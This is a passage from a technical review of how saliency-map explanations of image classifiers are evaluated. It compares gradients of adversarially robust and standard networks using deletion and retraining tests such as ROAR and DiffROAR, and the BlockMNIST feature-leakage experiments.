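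In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how much of an explanation two networks can share. They trained a separate network, called an explainer, to draw maps for a particular image classifier. They scored each map by the classifier's average confidence as they added the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image, minus its average confidence as they removed those pixels from the original. The classifiers were two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches of 16 or 32 pixels on a side.

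On the 16-pixel classifier, its own explainer scored 0.715 and the one borrowed from the 32-pixel classifier scored 0.650. On the 32-pixel classifier, its own explainer scored 0.723 and the borrowed one 0.683. Schinagl and colleagues find it plausible that an explainer can work on another classifier, because classifiers that answer correctly tend to rely on similar evidence in the object. The borrowed explainers still scored 6 to 9 per cent lower than the classifiers' own. A few steps of adjustment using the target classifier's gradients raised the borrowed explainers' scores to 0.739 and 0.737, so the explanations also depended on something specific to each classifier.

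Using one model's saliency map to explain another can give the wrong answer when evidence is redundant. Suppose two pixels always have the same value. A regularised model with weights of $(1, 1)$ then gives the same outputs as a model with weights of $(2, 0)$, but its map marks both pixels as important, even though the other model ignores the second.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on the user. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which inputs the bank's model uses. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success uses the model only as a means of finding them. In their experiments with linear models, a penalty on the squared weights made the model itself spread credit over correlated genes. The gradient penalty is the same penalty when the model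 is linear, so it may make a network's gradient a better guide to the data for the same reason.

The cross-model test therefore does not show that clean gradients are unfaithful to their own networks. A regularised network may use the evidence its map marks, and the baseline may use much of the same evidence. But the test cannot establish this, and it checked only the lowest-ranked pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. If people must use them, they recommend score-matched or gradient-penalty models, arguing that these models' gradients better estimate the gradient of the data distribution, which is a reason to trust the gradients as information about the data.

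### Making pictures with a classifier

Robust classifiers can also generate images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of one class. They changed its pixels step by step, within a limit, to lower an adversarially trained ResNet-50's loss for that class. They also used small variations of this procedure to fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small pictures and turn horses into zebras in images.

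On ImageNet, the classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is high when another network classifies the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. The classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and should be low. It scored 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other networks confident too.

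The classifier behind these ImageNet pictures was only 45 per cent accurate, yet its gradients could produce convincing pictures of a class. Recognisable class features in a gradient therefore don't guarantee that the classifier's decision is good, or that the gradient explains a particular mistake well.

But the pictures contain some information about how the classifier decides. Santurkar and colleagues changed images to lower the loss, which the softmax shift cannot affect, so their changes raised the probability of the chosen class. If adding stripes raises the probability of "zebra", the network responds to stripes. Srinivas and Fleuret raised single logits in their GAN-test, so their pictures could also include features that raise every logit together without changing the prediction.

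One failure in the zebra experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether gradients describe the classifier or the data. Santurkar and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist small changes to each pixel translated poorly between horses and zebras, which they attribute to the models relying on the background instead of the animal. The gradients could be faithfully showing a shortcut the classifier learned. But if zebras in the training photographs usually stand in different surroundings from horses, an accurate model of zebra photographs would include those surroundings too.

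The starting image also matters. The experiments in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* start from pure noise and follow the gradient of a class's log-probability until the network is more than 90 per cent confident. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images looked like noise for almost every network and class. Recognisable animals appeared only for a few classes in the most robust networks. By one measure, the images that these networks confidently accepted for a class varied in about 250 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Even a very robust classifier therefore has a poor implicit model of its classes far from real data.

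Other researchers use gradients from robust classifiers to steer diffusion models toward a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. Users want a gradient that follows the data for this purpose, whether or not it explains the classifier's decision.

### Training directly for clean gradients

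Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, made clean gradients a training goal. They chose a target direction $t_c(x)$ for every image and class, then minimised

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\sum_c \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_c(x),\, t_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary classification loss and the cosine is 1 when the gradient points exactly along the target. They used no adversarial examples.

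Three of their targets have the form $t_c(x) = r_c - x$, which points from the image $x$ to an image $r_c$ that represents class $c$. The representative was an arbitrary training photograph from the class, the average of all the class's photographs, or the one nearest to $x$. A fourth target came from a diffusion model. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could make changes with a total length of up to 0.5.

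| Target for the gradients | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.61 | 0.00 |
| One arbitrary photograph per class | 79.46 | 46.63 |
| Average photograph of the class | 81.41 | 47.25 |
| Nearest photograph of the class | 80.65 | 42.12 |
| Diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 |
| None (adversarial training) | 86.79 | 60.82 |

The training changed how the networks responded to images, since raising $\lambda$ made them more robust as well as better aligned. A developer who used only the softmax shift could change the logit gradients without changing the predictions, so the accuracy under attack would have stayed at zero.

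Still, the targets had nothing to do with how any existing network decides. If the gradient of every logit equalled $r_c - x$ everywhere, for one fixed photograph $r_c$ per class, each logit would be

$$z_c(x) = -\tfrac12\|x - r_c\|^2 + b_c$$

with some constant $b_c$ for each class. The network would then compare each image with ten stored photographs and choose the nearest, after a fixed adjustment for each class. That would be a crude way to recognise animals and vehicles. The actual networks met the targets only partly, because they also had to classify correctly and the cosine ignores the length of the gradient. Part of the target also leaves the decision alone. The term $-x$ is the same for every class, so a network can match it with a common shift of the logits.

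Once developers train a network to produce clean maps, a clean map may show only that the training worked, so it is no longer independent evidence that the network uses sensible features. The gradient is still the exact slope of the logit, and the robustness is real. But it takes a separate test to find out which parts of a photograph the network needs for its answer, because neither the clean map nor the robustness shows this.

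### The ideal classifier's gradient

A good reply to the sceptical hypothesis is that a gradient can both resemble the data and reflect the decision, because, by the Bayes-optimal theorem, the gradient of the best possible classifier also follows the structure of the data. Ganz and colleagues built their diffusion target on this idea by subtracting the score of images in general from the score of the class. For the image $(0.5, 3)$, subtracting about $(-0.04, -3)$ from the "cat" score of $(0.5, -3)$ leaves $(0.54, 0)$, which describes the decision even though it comes entirely from the data.

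Srinivas and colleagues later revised the original hypothesis along these lines, proposing that clean gradients follow the signal rather than the whole data distribution. If they are right, a clean gradient from an accurate robust model is much more relevant to the model's decision than Srinivas and Fleuret feared.

The reply defends the gradient of a log-probability better than the gradient of a logit, because the logit's gradient may still include the score of images in general. It also works only to the extent that the network is close to ideal. People often consult a saliency map because they suspect that a network is not ideal, for example that it recognises a disease from a marker on the X-ray. They need a map that departs from the ideal whenever the network does, and a map's resemblance to the data cannot show that it would do this.

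A map's structured appearance is even weaker evidence that it describes the classifier. Bordt, Akata and colleagues note that the part of any map that lies along the data manifold will look structured, even if the map began as random numbers. Such a map can trace parts of the object without containing any information about a classifier.

Even an ideal classifier's gradient can mark pixels that carry no information about the label. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) calls these pixels suppressors. Suppose pixel $x_1$ records the signal plus glare, and pixel $x_2$ records only the glare. The best classifier uses $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the glare, and its gradient is $(1, -1)$. The second pixel is unrelated to the label, but the classifier uses it, so a map that left it out would be unfaithful. A faithful gradient may therefore look less sensible than one that marks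 only the informative pixels.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

Testing whether clean gradients describe the classifier or the data requires networks that use different evidence from the same images. Yang and Kim (2019) built two such networks in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every kind of object in every kind of scene, then trained one network to classify the object and the other to classify the scene. Removing the objects confirmed that the networks used different parts of the images. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent.

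Yang and Kim compare how much importance a method gives the object in each network's map. One could test the sceptical hypothesis by training both networks adversarially and comparing their gradients. If the gradients describe the data, each map should show both the dog and the bedroom, because both are part of a typical picture under either set of labels. If they describe the decision, the object network's map should mark the dog and the scene network's map should mark the bedroom.

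Running the test with both logits and log-probabilities would show where any failure came from. If the log-probability maps separated the dog from the bedroom but the logit maps did not, the likely cause would be the part that all the logits share. When the experimenter removes pixels, each map should also predict its own network's behaviour better than the other network's map does. Shared evidence could hide such a difference in Srinivas and Fleuret's cross-model test, but here the two networks' labels depend on different evidence.

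Clark and colleagues ran a related experiment on ordinary networks that told cats from dogs. A faint watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when the watermark stopped predicting the label.

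The maps hardly reflected this difference. For all five methods tested, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the map gave that area. Whether the watermark had predicted the label during training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

This is strong evidence that a map can reflect the image instead of what the network learned, but it leaves open whether this happens with robust models. Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a related form of SHAP, two kinds of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, which changes the backward pass much as guided backpropagation does. They also ignored the signs of the scores, which makes the outline of the input more likely to appear in the map. The plain gradient of a robust model is not multiplied by the pixel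 values or computed with an altered backward pass, either of which can copy the watermark into the map.

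## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

A deletion test checks a saliency map directly by removing the pixels it marks as important and measuring how far the network's score for the class falls. Heo and colleagues did much the same with their manipulated network. The test meets Jacovi and Goldberg's condition that nobody should judge the map by eye.

A network cannot process an image with missing pixels, so the experimenter has to replace them with something, such as black or the average colour. The network's score may then fall because the evidence is gone, or because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from about 77 per cent to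 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information about the object was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had not learned to deal with the masking.

### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network does badly on the altered test images, the removed pixels must have carried information about the label.

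The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative inputs last, seemed to work, because removing the uninformative inputs quickly lowered accuracy. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative inputs, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

The main experiments used ImageNet, one set of photographs of birds and one of food, with five new networks trained for each type of map and each level of removal. On all three datasets and at every level, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients or integrated gradients did *less* damage than removing random pixels. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant of SmoothGrad that squares each noisy map before averaging, did far more damage than using either of the other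 two rankings.

In a separate experiment, Hooker and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest. The table combines the ImageNet results from both experiments and shows the accuracy of new networks, in per cent, when only a tenth of each image remained.

| Ranking | Highest-ranked tenth remains | Lowest-ranked tenth remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 65.8 | 65.9 |
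| Plain gradient | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3 | 11.1 |

In the last column, which ROAR uses and where lower is better, the plain gradient does about 3 points worse than a random ranking. In the other column, where higher is better, it does 4 points better. The tenths of the image that the gradient ranked highest and lowest were both more informative than a random tenth.

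The likely reason is that the main ranking kept the signs of the slopes. Pixels with the steepest positive slopes ranked at the top, those with the steepest negative slopes at the bottom, and those with almost no effect in the middle. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients, so that only their size counted, the rankings did slightly better than random. The usual gradient map also ignores signs, so "no better than random" slightly understates how well it does.

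Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the Sign issue and explain how it can mislead a retrained network. Suppose the upright stroke of a handwritten 7 is also the main evidence for a 1. The stroke may then get a negative score in the map for "7" and a positive one in the map for "1". ROAR removes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s, so a new network can learn that a stroke means "7". Cai and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, masking makes such shared evidence a better guide to the label.

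The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. When a tenth of each image was left, new networks reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on random pixels, 72.6 per cent on the pixels that plain gradients ranked highest and 74.1 per cent on those ranked lowest. Gradients would therefore seem better than random selection in a test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, but worse in a test that removes them.

### Clues in the shape of the mask

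Retraining can also cause a good map to get a bad score. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good map marks the object. After the experimenter blanks out the object, a new network trained on the altered pictures can still solve the task from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy stays high, which ROAR treats as a sign that the map missed the important pixels.

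In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, black and white pictures that showed which pixels a map had selected but not their values. For one kind of map, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs.

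Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the masking harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When several neighbouring pixels are missing, the method solves their equations together, then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise a filled-in pixel by the exact formula. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring values being similar.

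The new filling made the results much more consistent. With a fixed colour, the ranking of eight explanation methods when the top pixels were removed first was unrelated to their ranking when the bottom pixels were removed first (rank correlation −0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. This cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. More importantly for faithfulness, it meant that the test used the original network instead of a retrained one.

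ROAR and ROAD both seem to give better scores to saliency maps that remove pixels in blocks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring cannot add any information about the network, yet one common blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Blurred maps remove pixels in blocks, and while a network can guess much of a picture from scattered pixels, it cannot guess a bird's head from the branch beside it. On photographs of birds, removing 90 per cent of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 62 per cent accuracy, while removing a single random block of the same size left it with 5 per cent. This bias may also explain some of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that the method tended to remove whole objects.

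Song and colleagues also proved that a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all information about the model. Their example has two pixels, and only the first reveals the label. A map that marks the first pixel for every model gets a perfect score, which is higher than the score of a map that changes with the model and marks the second pixel for a model that uses it.

### Robust and standard networks under ROAR

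Robust models have smoother gradients than standard models, so they might do well in such tests for the wrong reason. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) made an early comparison of the two kinds of model and argued that researchers could improve explanations by changing the network instead of the explanation method.

They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial attacks of different strengths. They ranked the pixels in each photograph by the network's loss gradient, or by that gradient multiplied by the input, and masked the photographs by either removing the top pixels or keeping them. They then trained new networks on the masked photographs. For both kinds of masking, they scored each map by its advantage over a random ranking, summed over five levels of masking from 10 to 90 per cent.

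The scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the plain gradient when the attacker's budget limited the total length of the change and the experimenters kept the top pixels. Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes the gradient better reflect the network's internal representation.

Their own results give a reason for caution because, apart from the same exception, the less accurate a network was on ordinary photographs, the better its gradients scored. A less accurate network makes poorer use of the information in a photograph, but its gradient was better at locating that information. This would make sense if the score measures how much information the marked pixels contain rather than how the network uses them.

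Kim and colleagues found that adversarial examples for robust networks lie closer to an estimated data manifold than those for standard networks. They conjectured that adversarial training straightens a decision boundary that ordinary training leaves tilted toward unrealistic directions. Their direct test of this conjecture had only two inputs.

### The DiffROAR experiment

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested the assumption that inputs with steeper slopes matter more to the prediction. ROAR examines only what is left after removing the top of a ranking, so they compared the two ends directly:

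$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A}, k) = P_M\big(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{top}}\big) - P_M\big(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{bottom}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the ranking and $k$ is the share of each image to keep. $P_M$ is the test accuracy of a new network with architecture $M$, trained on images that keep only their top-ranked or bottom-ranked share, with every other value set to zero. If new networks reach 70 per cent on the top-ranked pixels and 60 per cent on the bottom-ranked ones, DiffROAR is 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative value means the pixels with the flattest slopes were more useful than those with the steepest.

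Shah and colleagues ranked the inputs by the absolute value of the slope of the predicted class's logit, so the Sign issue does not affect the main results. They kept between 5 and 100 per cent of each image and averaged five runs. The four datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, which has 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

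| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, standard model | DiffROAR, robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher when keeping 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | No better than a random ranking for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative when keeping less than 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative when keeping less than 40% | Positive |

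On all four datasets, DiffROAR also rose with the attack budget used in training, whatever share of the image was kept. On SVHN, for one robust network, keeping only the top-ranked 5 per cent of values gave an accuracy about 40 points higher than keeping only the bottom-ranked 5 per cent.

The values for the standard ResNets were negative, which means that gradients did worse than chance on these photographs, even though the ranking ignored signs. Hooker and colleagues had found that gradients were little better than chance.

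Shah and colleagues checked whether their experimental choices could explain the difference between standard and robust models. On CIFAR-10, they tried three more architectures, keeping 20 per cent of each image. The standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and the robust versions about 15. Changing the learning rate and other retraining settings made no important difference, nor did filling the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros. The results were also similar for the gradient of the loss, which the softmax shift cannot affect.

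The sign of the slopes mattered more. When they ranked the inputs by signed slopes, adjusted for the sign of the input, a standard ResNet18 did better on CIFAR-10 than it had with unsigned slopes, though still worse than robust versions. Hooker and colleagues had found that ignoring the sign helped. The two experiments used different scores, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither way of ranking is a safe default.

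Shah and colleagues also asked whether the poor gradients of standard models were left over from the random starting weights. Gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them, so remnants of the original gradients are unlikely to be the main cause. The check is less decisive about leftover weights, because random weights in an early layer can still shape the gradient after the later layers have changed.

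### Information about the label and evidence the network used

A more basic limitation of DiffROAR is that it uses the original network only to rank the pixels. After that, the score depends on the ranked pixels, the labels and the new networks. If someone presented a robust ResNet50's maps as explanations of a standard ResNet50, their score would be the same. DiffROAR measures whether a map marks pixels that carry information about the label, which is a property of the data. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original one.

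This assumption can fail in a way that would produce their main result. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. If a standard classifier averages the weak features and ignores the strong one, its gradient correctly ranks the strong feature last. The best new classifier is then right about 90 per cent of the time using the 1,000 top-ranked features, which are all weak, and about 97 per cent of the time using the 1,000 bottom-ranked features, which include the strong one. DiffROAR is therefore about −7 points.

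The gradient of a robust classifier that uses only the strong feature ranks that feature first, so its DiffROAR is about +7 points. Both gradients are faithful to their classifiers, but changing the classifier raises DiffROAR as if the explanation had improved.

Nobody has shown that the standard ResNets scored badly for this reason. But the example shows that a faithful gradient can get a negative score, and that comparing scores between models can't separate differences in map quality from differences in the information the models use. The same objection applies to the scores of Kim and colleagues.

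Redundant pixels can make a faithful map score poorly even when only one model is being explained. If two pixels always match and the model uses only the first, a faithful map marks the first. A new network trained without that pixel learns to use the second and loses no accuracy.

### How much depends on the masking

Cai and colleagues stayed closer to the original network by retraining only its last layer on the masked images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.8 per cent when they kept the tenth of the pixels that plain gradients ranked highest, 20.0 per cent when they kept the lowest-ranked tenth, and 19.1 per cent when they kept a random tenth. Plain gradients therefore did about as well as random selection in both versions of the test. With full retraining, they had done 9 points better or 11 points worse, depending on which pixels remained. On handwritten digits and another set of photographs,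 plain gradients did better than random selection in both versions when only the last layer was retrained.

Cai and colleagues support their tests partly by noting that integrated gradients rank first in most of them, as they expect from theory. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because a test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. On one vision transformer, integrated gradients did no better than chance in their preferred tests.

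The choice of filling can matter as much as the retraining. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests without retraining on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with a fixed value: one far darker than any in the scans, one far brighter, or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations, so no filling is needed.

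The table shows the network's average confidence as patches are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. Lower values are better. HiResCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell. Gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across its layers.

| Ranking | Very dark | Darkest in scan | Very bright | Attention masking |
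|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the very dark filling, all the methods look about as good as a random ranking, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With attention masking, the same maps are clearly better than random. The order of the top two methods also changes with the filling, but their scores are too close for the change in order to mean much.

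The study covers one network, which was right on only 57 per cent of test scans, and it includes no robust models or plain input gradients. It still shows that a poor choice of filling for the removed pixels can hide nearly all the difference between an informative map and a random one. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which is not available for the convolutional networks used in most of the robustness experiments.

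### How much of the robust models' advantage survives

The advantage of robust models holds up well as a finding about where the information in an image lies. It appeared on four datasets and several architectures, and it grew steadily with the training budget. The graininess of standard gradients cannot by itself explain their negative scores, because a random ranking is also very grainy but scores zero. Blurring probably helps a map less in DiffROAR than in ROAR, because the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels in a blurred map both come in patches.

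The size of the advantage is less certain. A robust model's top pixels often trace the object, so a new network may be able to recognise the class partly from the outline of the mask. Filling the gaps with random noise does not rule this out, because a network may learn to detect noise as easily as zeros. Running DiffROAR with Rong and colleagues' filling, which is harder to detect, would show how much the outline contributes. A map could also score well by marking the middle of every photograph, where the object usually is. Shah and colleagues partly checked for this by using the gradients of linear models, which are the same for every image, as a baseline. On Fashion MNIST, the robust networks did better than this baseline and the standard ones mostly did not.

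The advantage is much weaker as evidence of faithfulness. The most relevant evidence is a version of DiffROAR that Shah and colleagues ran without retraining, which measures how the original network responds to the masked images. The robust ResNets still passed and the standard ones still failed, but both robust and standard fully connected networks passed. Shah and colleagues distrust these results because the masked images are so unlike the training data, especially when few pixels remain. Their concern is fair, but this version at least tests the network whose map is in question. The results give some support to the view that adversarial training makes the gradients of convolutional networks a better guide to those networks' behaviour on photographs, but they don't support a general rule.

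A stronger test would keep each network fixed, fill in the removed pixels so that they don't stand out, and blur the standard model's map to match the smoothness of the robust model's. It would also test each map on the other network, as in the experiment suggested for Yang and Kim's object and scene networks. Even then, nobody would know in advance which pixels each network used, which is why Shah and colleagues also built the BlockMNIST dataset.

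## Tests on images where the true evidence is known

Researchers can build images in which only one part predicts the label, so that they know in advance which pixels a network uses. They train a network on the images, confirm that it relies on that part, and then check what the saliency map highlights.

Some papers skip the confirmation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes circles, squares and triangles onto busy backgrounds and assumes that a network will use the shapes. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) places shapes made of four squares on noisy backgrounds and treats importance outside the shape as an error, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same images. In some of these images, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, so a network could use the background to cancel noise in the shape, as in the earlier example of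 glare. If it did, a map that marked those background pixels would be faithful but would get a worse score.

### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST from 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten 0s and 1s. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains the digit, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, contains a square crossed by diagonal lines and looks the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

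Standard and robust versions of a ResNet18 and a fully connected network all reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on test images. The networks could have inferred the label only from the digit, and blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged.

The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues also counted the highest-ranked pixels and found that a much larger share fell in the null block for the standard networks than for the robust ones. They got the same result with 2s and 4s, with 3s and 7s, and with all ten digits.

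They suspected that the gradients of standard networks marked the null block because a digit could have appeared there, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained such networks on images where the digit was always in the top block. The gradients then highlighted only the digit, although the null block still contained the same square, so the square alone can't explain the marks in the first experiment.

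The networks trained with the digit on top were about 55 per cent accurate when it was at the bottom, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so they had learned to recognise digits only at the top. A network trained on both positions presumably learns to recognise digits in both, and its gradient highlights both.

Shah and colleagues also tried five other kinds of map: integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records how the output changes. All five highlighted the null block in standard networks. In robust networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18 still highlighted it.

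Occlusion measures real changes in the output, so given the occlusion result, hiding parts of the null block must have changed the standard networks' scores at least slightly, even though blanking the whole block rarely changed the label. Some of the leaked importance may therefore reflect a real effect on the score that was too small to change the label.

### Feature leakage with ten numbers

Shah and colleagues analysed leakage in a simpler version of the task, where each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or $-1$, and that value is the label. The other nine are zero. For example, the input $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has the label 1.

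The standard network that they derive for this task computes, apart from a constant factor,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(1+s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)\big], \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

In every example, both $s$ and $f$ equal the label. Between $-1$ and 1, $f = s$, so the slope is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five. At exactly $s = 1$, the slope changes from 1 to one half, but it is still the same for all of the first five. The gradient shows which places *can* hold the signal, but not which one does in this input.

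The robust network that they propose has a separate threshold for each place:

$$g(x) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

In the example, the third number contributes 1 and the rest contribute nothing. The zeros are well below the threshold, so changing them slightly has no effect. The gradient is 1.5 for the third number and 0 for the others, as one would hope.

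Adversarial training would favour $g$ because it withstands an attack that fools $f$. If the attacker can change each number by 0.35, lowering the first five reduces $s$ from 1 to $-0.75$, and $f$ gives the wrong answer. The same attack reduces $g$ only to about 0.38, which still gives the right answer. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on this task, and trained the robust one against changes of up to 0.35. All the networks were 100 per cent accurate. The standard network's gradient weighted all five places equally, while the robust network's gradient picked out the right one.

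They left open how adversarial training reduces leakage in image networks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) partly answers this by arguing that adversarial training acts like an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds up absolute values and favours solutions with few nonzero entries. In the ten-number task, changing every number by a small amount $\epsilon$ can lower $f$ by $5\epsilon$ but $g$ by only $1.5\epsilon$, because $g$ has a single nonzero slope. But a sparse map can still mark the wrong place, so sparsity doesn't fully explain why the robust networks' maps marked the digit.

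The theorem is more general than this example because it allows each place to hold a block of several numbers with a little noise. It assumes a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, and relies on an earlier result that gradient descent on such a network, if it converges, reaches a max-margin classifier. For a given size of weights, such a classifier gives the correct label the largest possible lead on the hardest example. The theorem proves that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block that can hold the signal. It does not prove that this is the only max-margin classifier, or that training must find it.

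The theory for robust networks is less complete. Shah and colleagues prove that the gradient of $g$ picks out the right number, but they only conjecture that adversarial training leads to $g$. They state the conjecture for budgets close to 0.5, but it cannot be quite right there, because $g$ gives wrong answers once the budget exceeds 0.4. Raising the threshold from one third to one half would fix this, and the gradient would still pick out the right number.

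### What produced the output and what would change it

Whether leakage makes a gradient unfaithful depends on what the gradient is meant to explain. Suppose a user wants to know which number produced the output for the input with a 1 in third place. Setting that number to zero reduces $f$ from 1 to 0, and the other numbers are already zero, so the third number is entirely responsible for the output. The leaked gradient, however, assigns equal importance to four places that contain zeros.

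The leaked gradient is useful if the user asks what would *change* the output, because it shows where contrary evidence could appear. Putting a $-1$ in any of the four empty places would cancel the existing evidence and reduce $f$ to 0. The robust network responds to contrary evidence in the same way, and a $-1$ in second place also reduces $g$ to 0. But the gradient of $g$ doesn't show this, since it describes only small changes and is zero there.

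A doctor might find both answers useful, since it can matter where a shadow would have changed the diagnosis. But a saliency map doesn't distinguish between them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but warn that people could take the marks on the null block to mean that the square itself was important. In this task, the robust gradient is better at showing which part of the image led to the prediction.

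Gradient times input would also solve the problem in the ten-number task, because it gives every zero a score of zero. It would not reliably do so in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains a visible pattern.

### How much leakage robust training removes

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) measured leakage on BlockMNIST with integrated gradients in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*. Their measure is the average norm of the scores in the null block, which would be zero if the map gave that block no importance. The attack in the table limits how much each pixel can change.

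| Training | Leakage | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12 | 0.00 |
| Standard, with softplus units | 3.533 | 98.52 | 0.02 |
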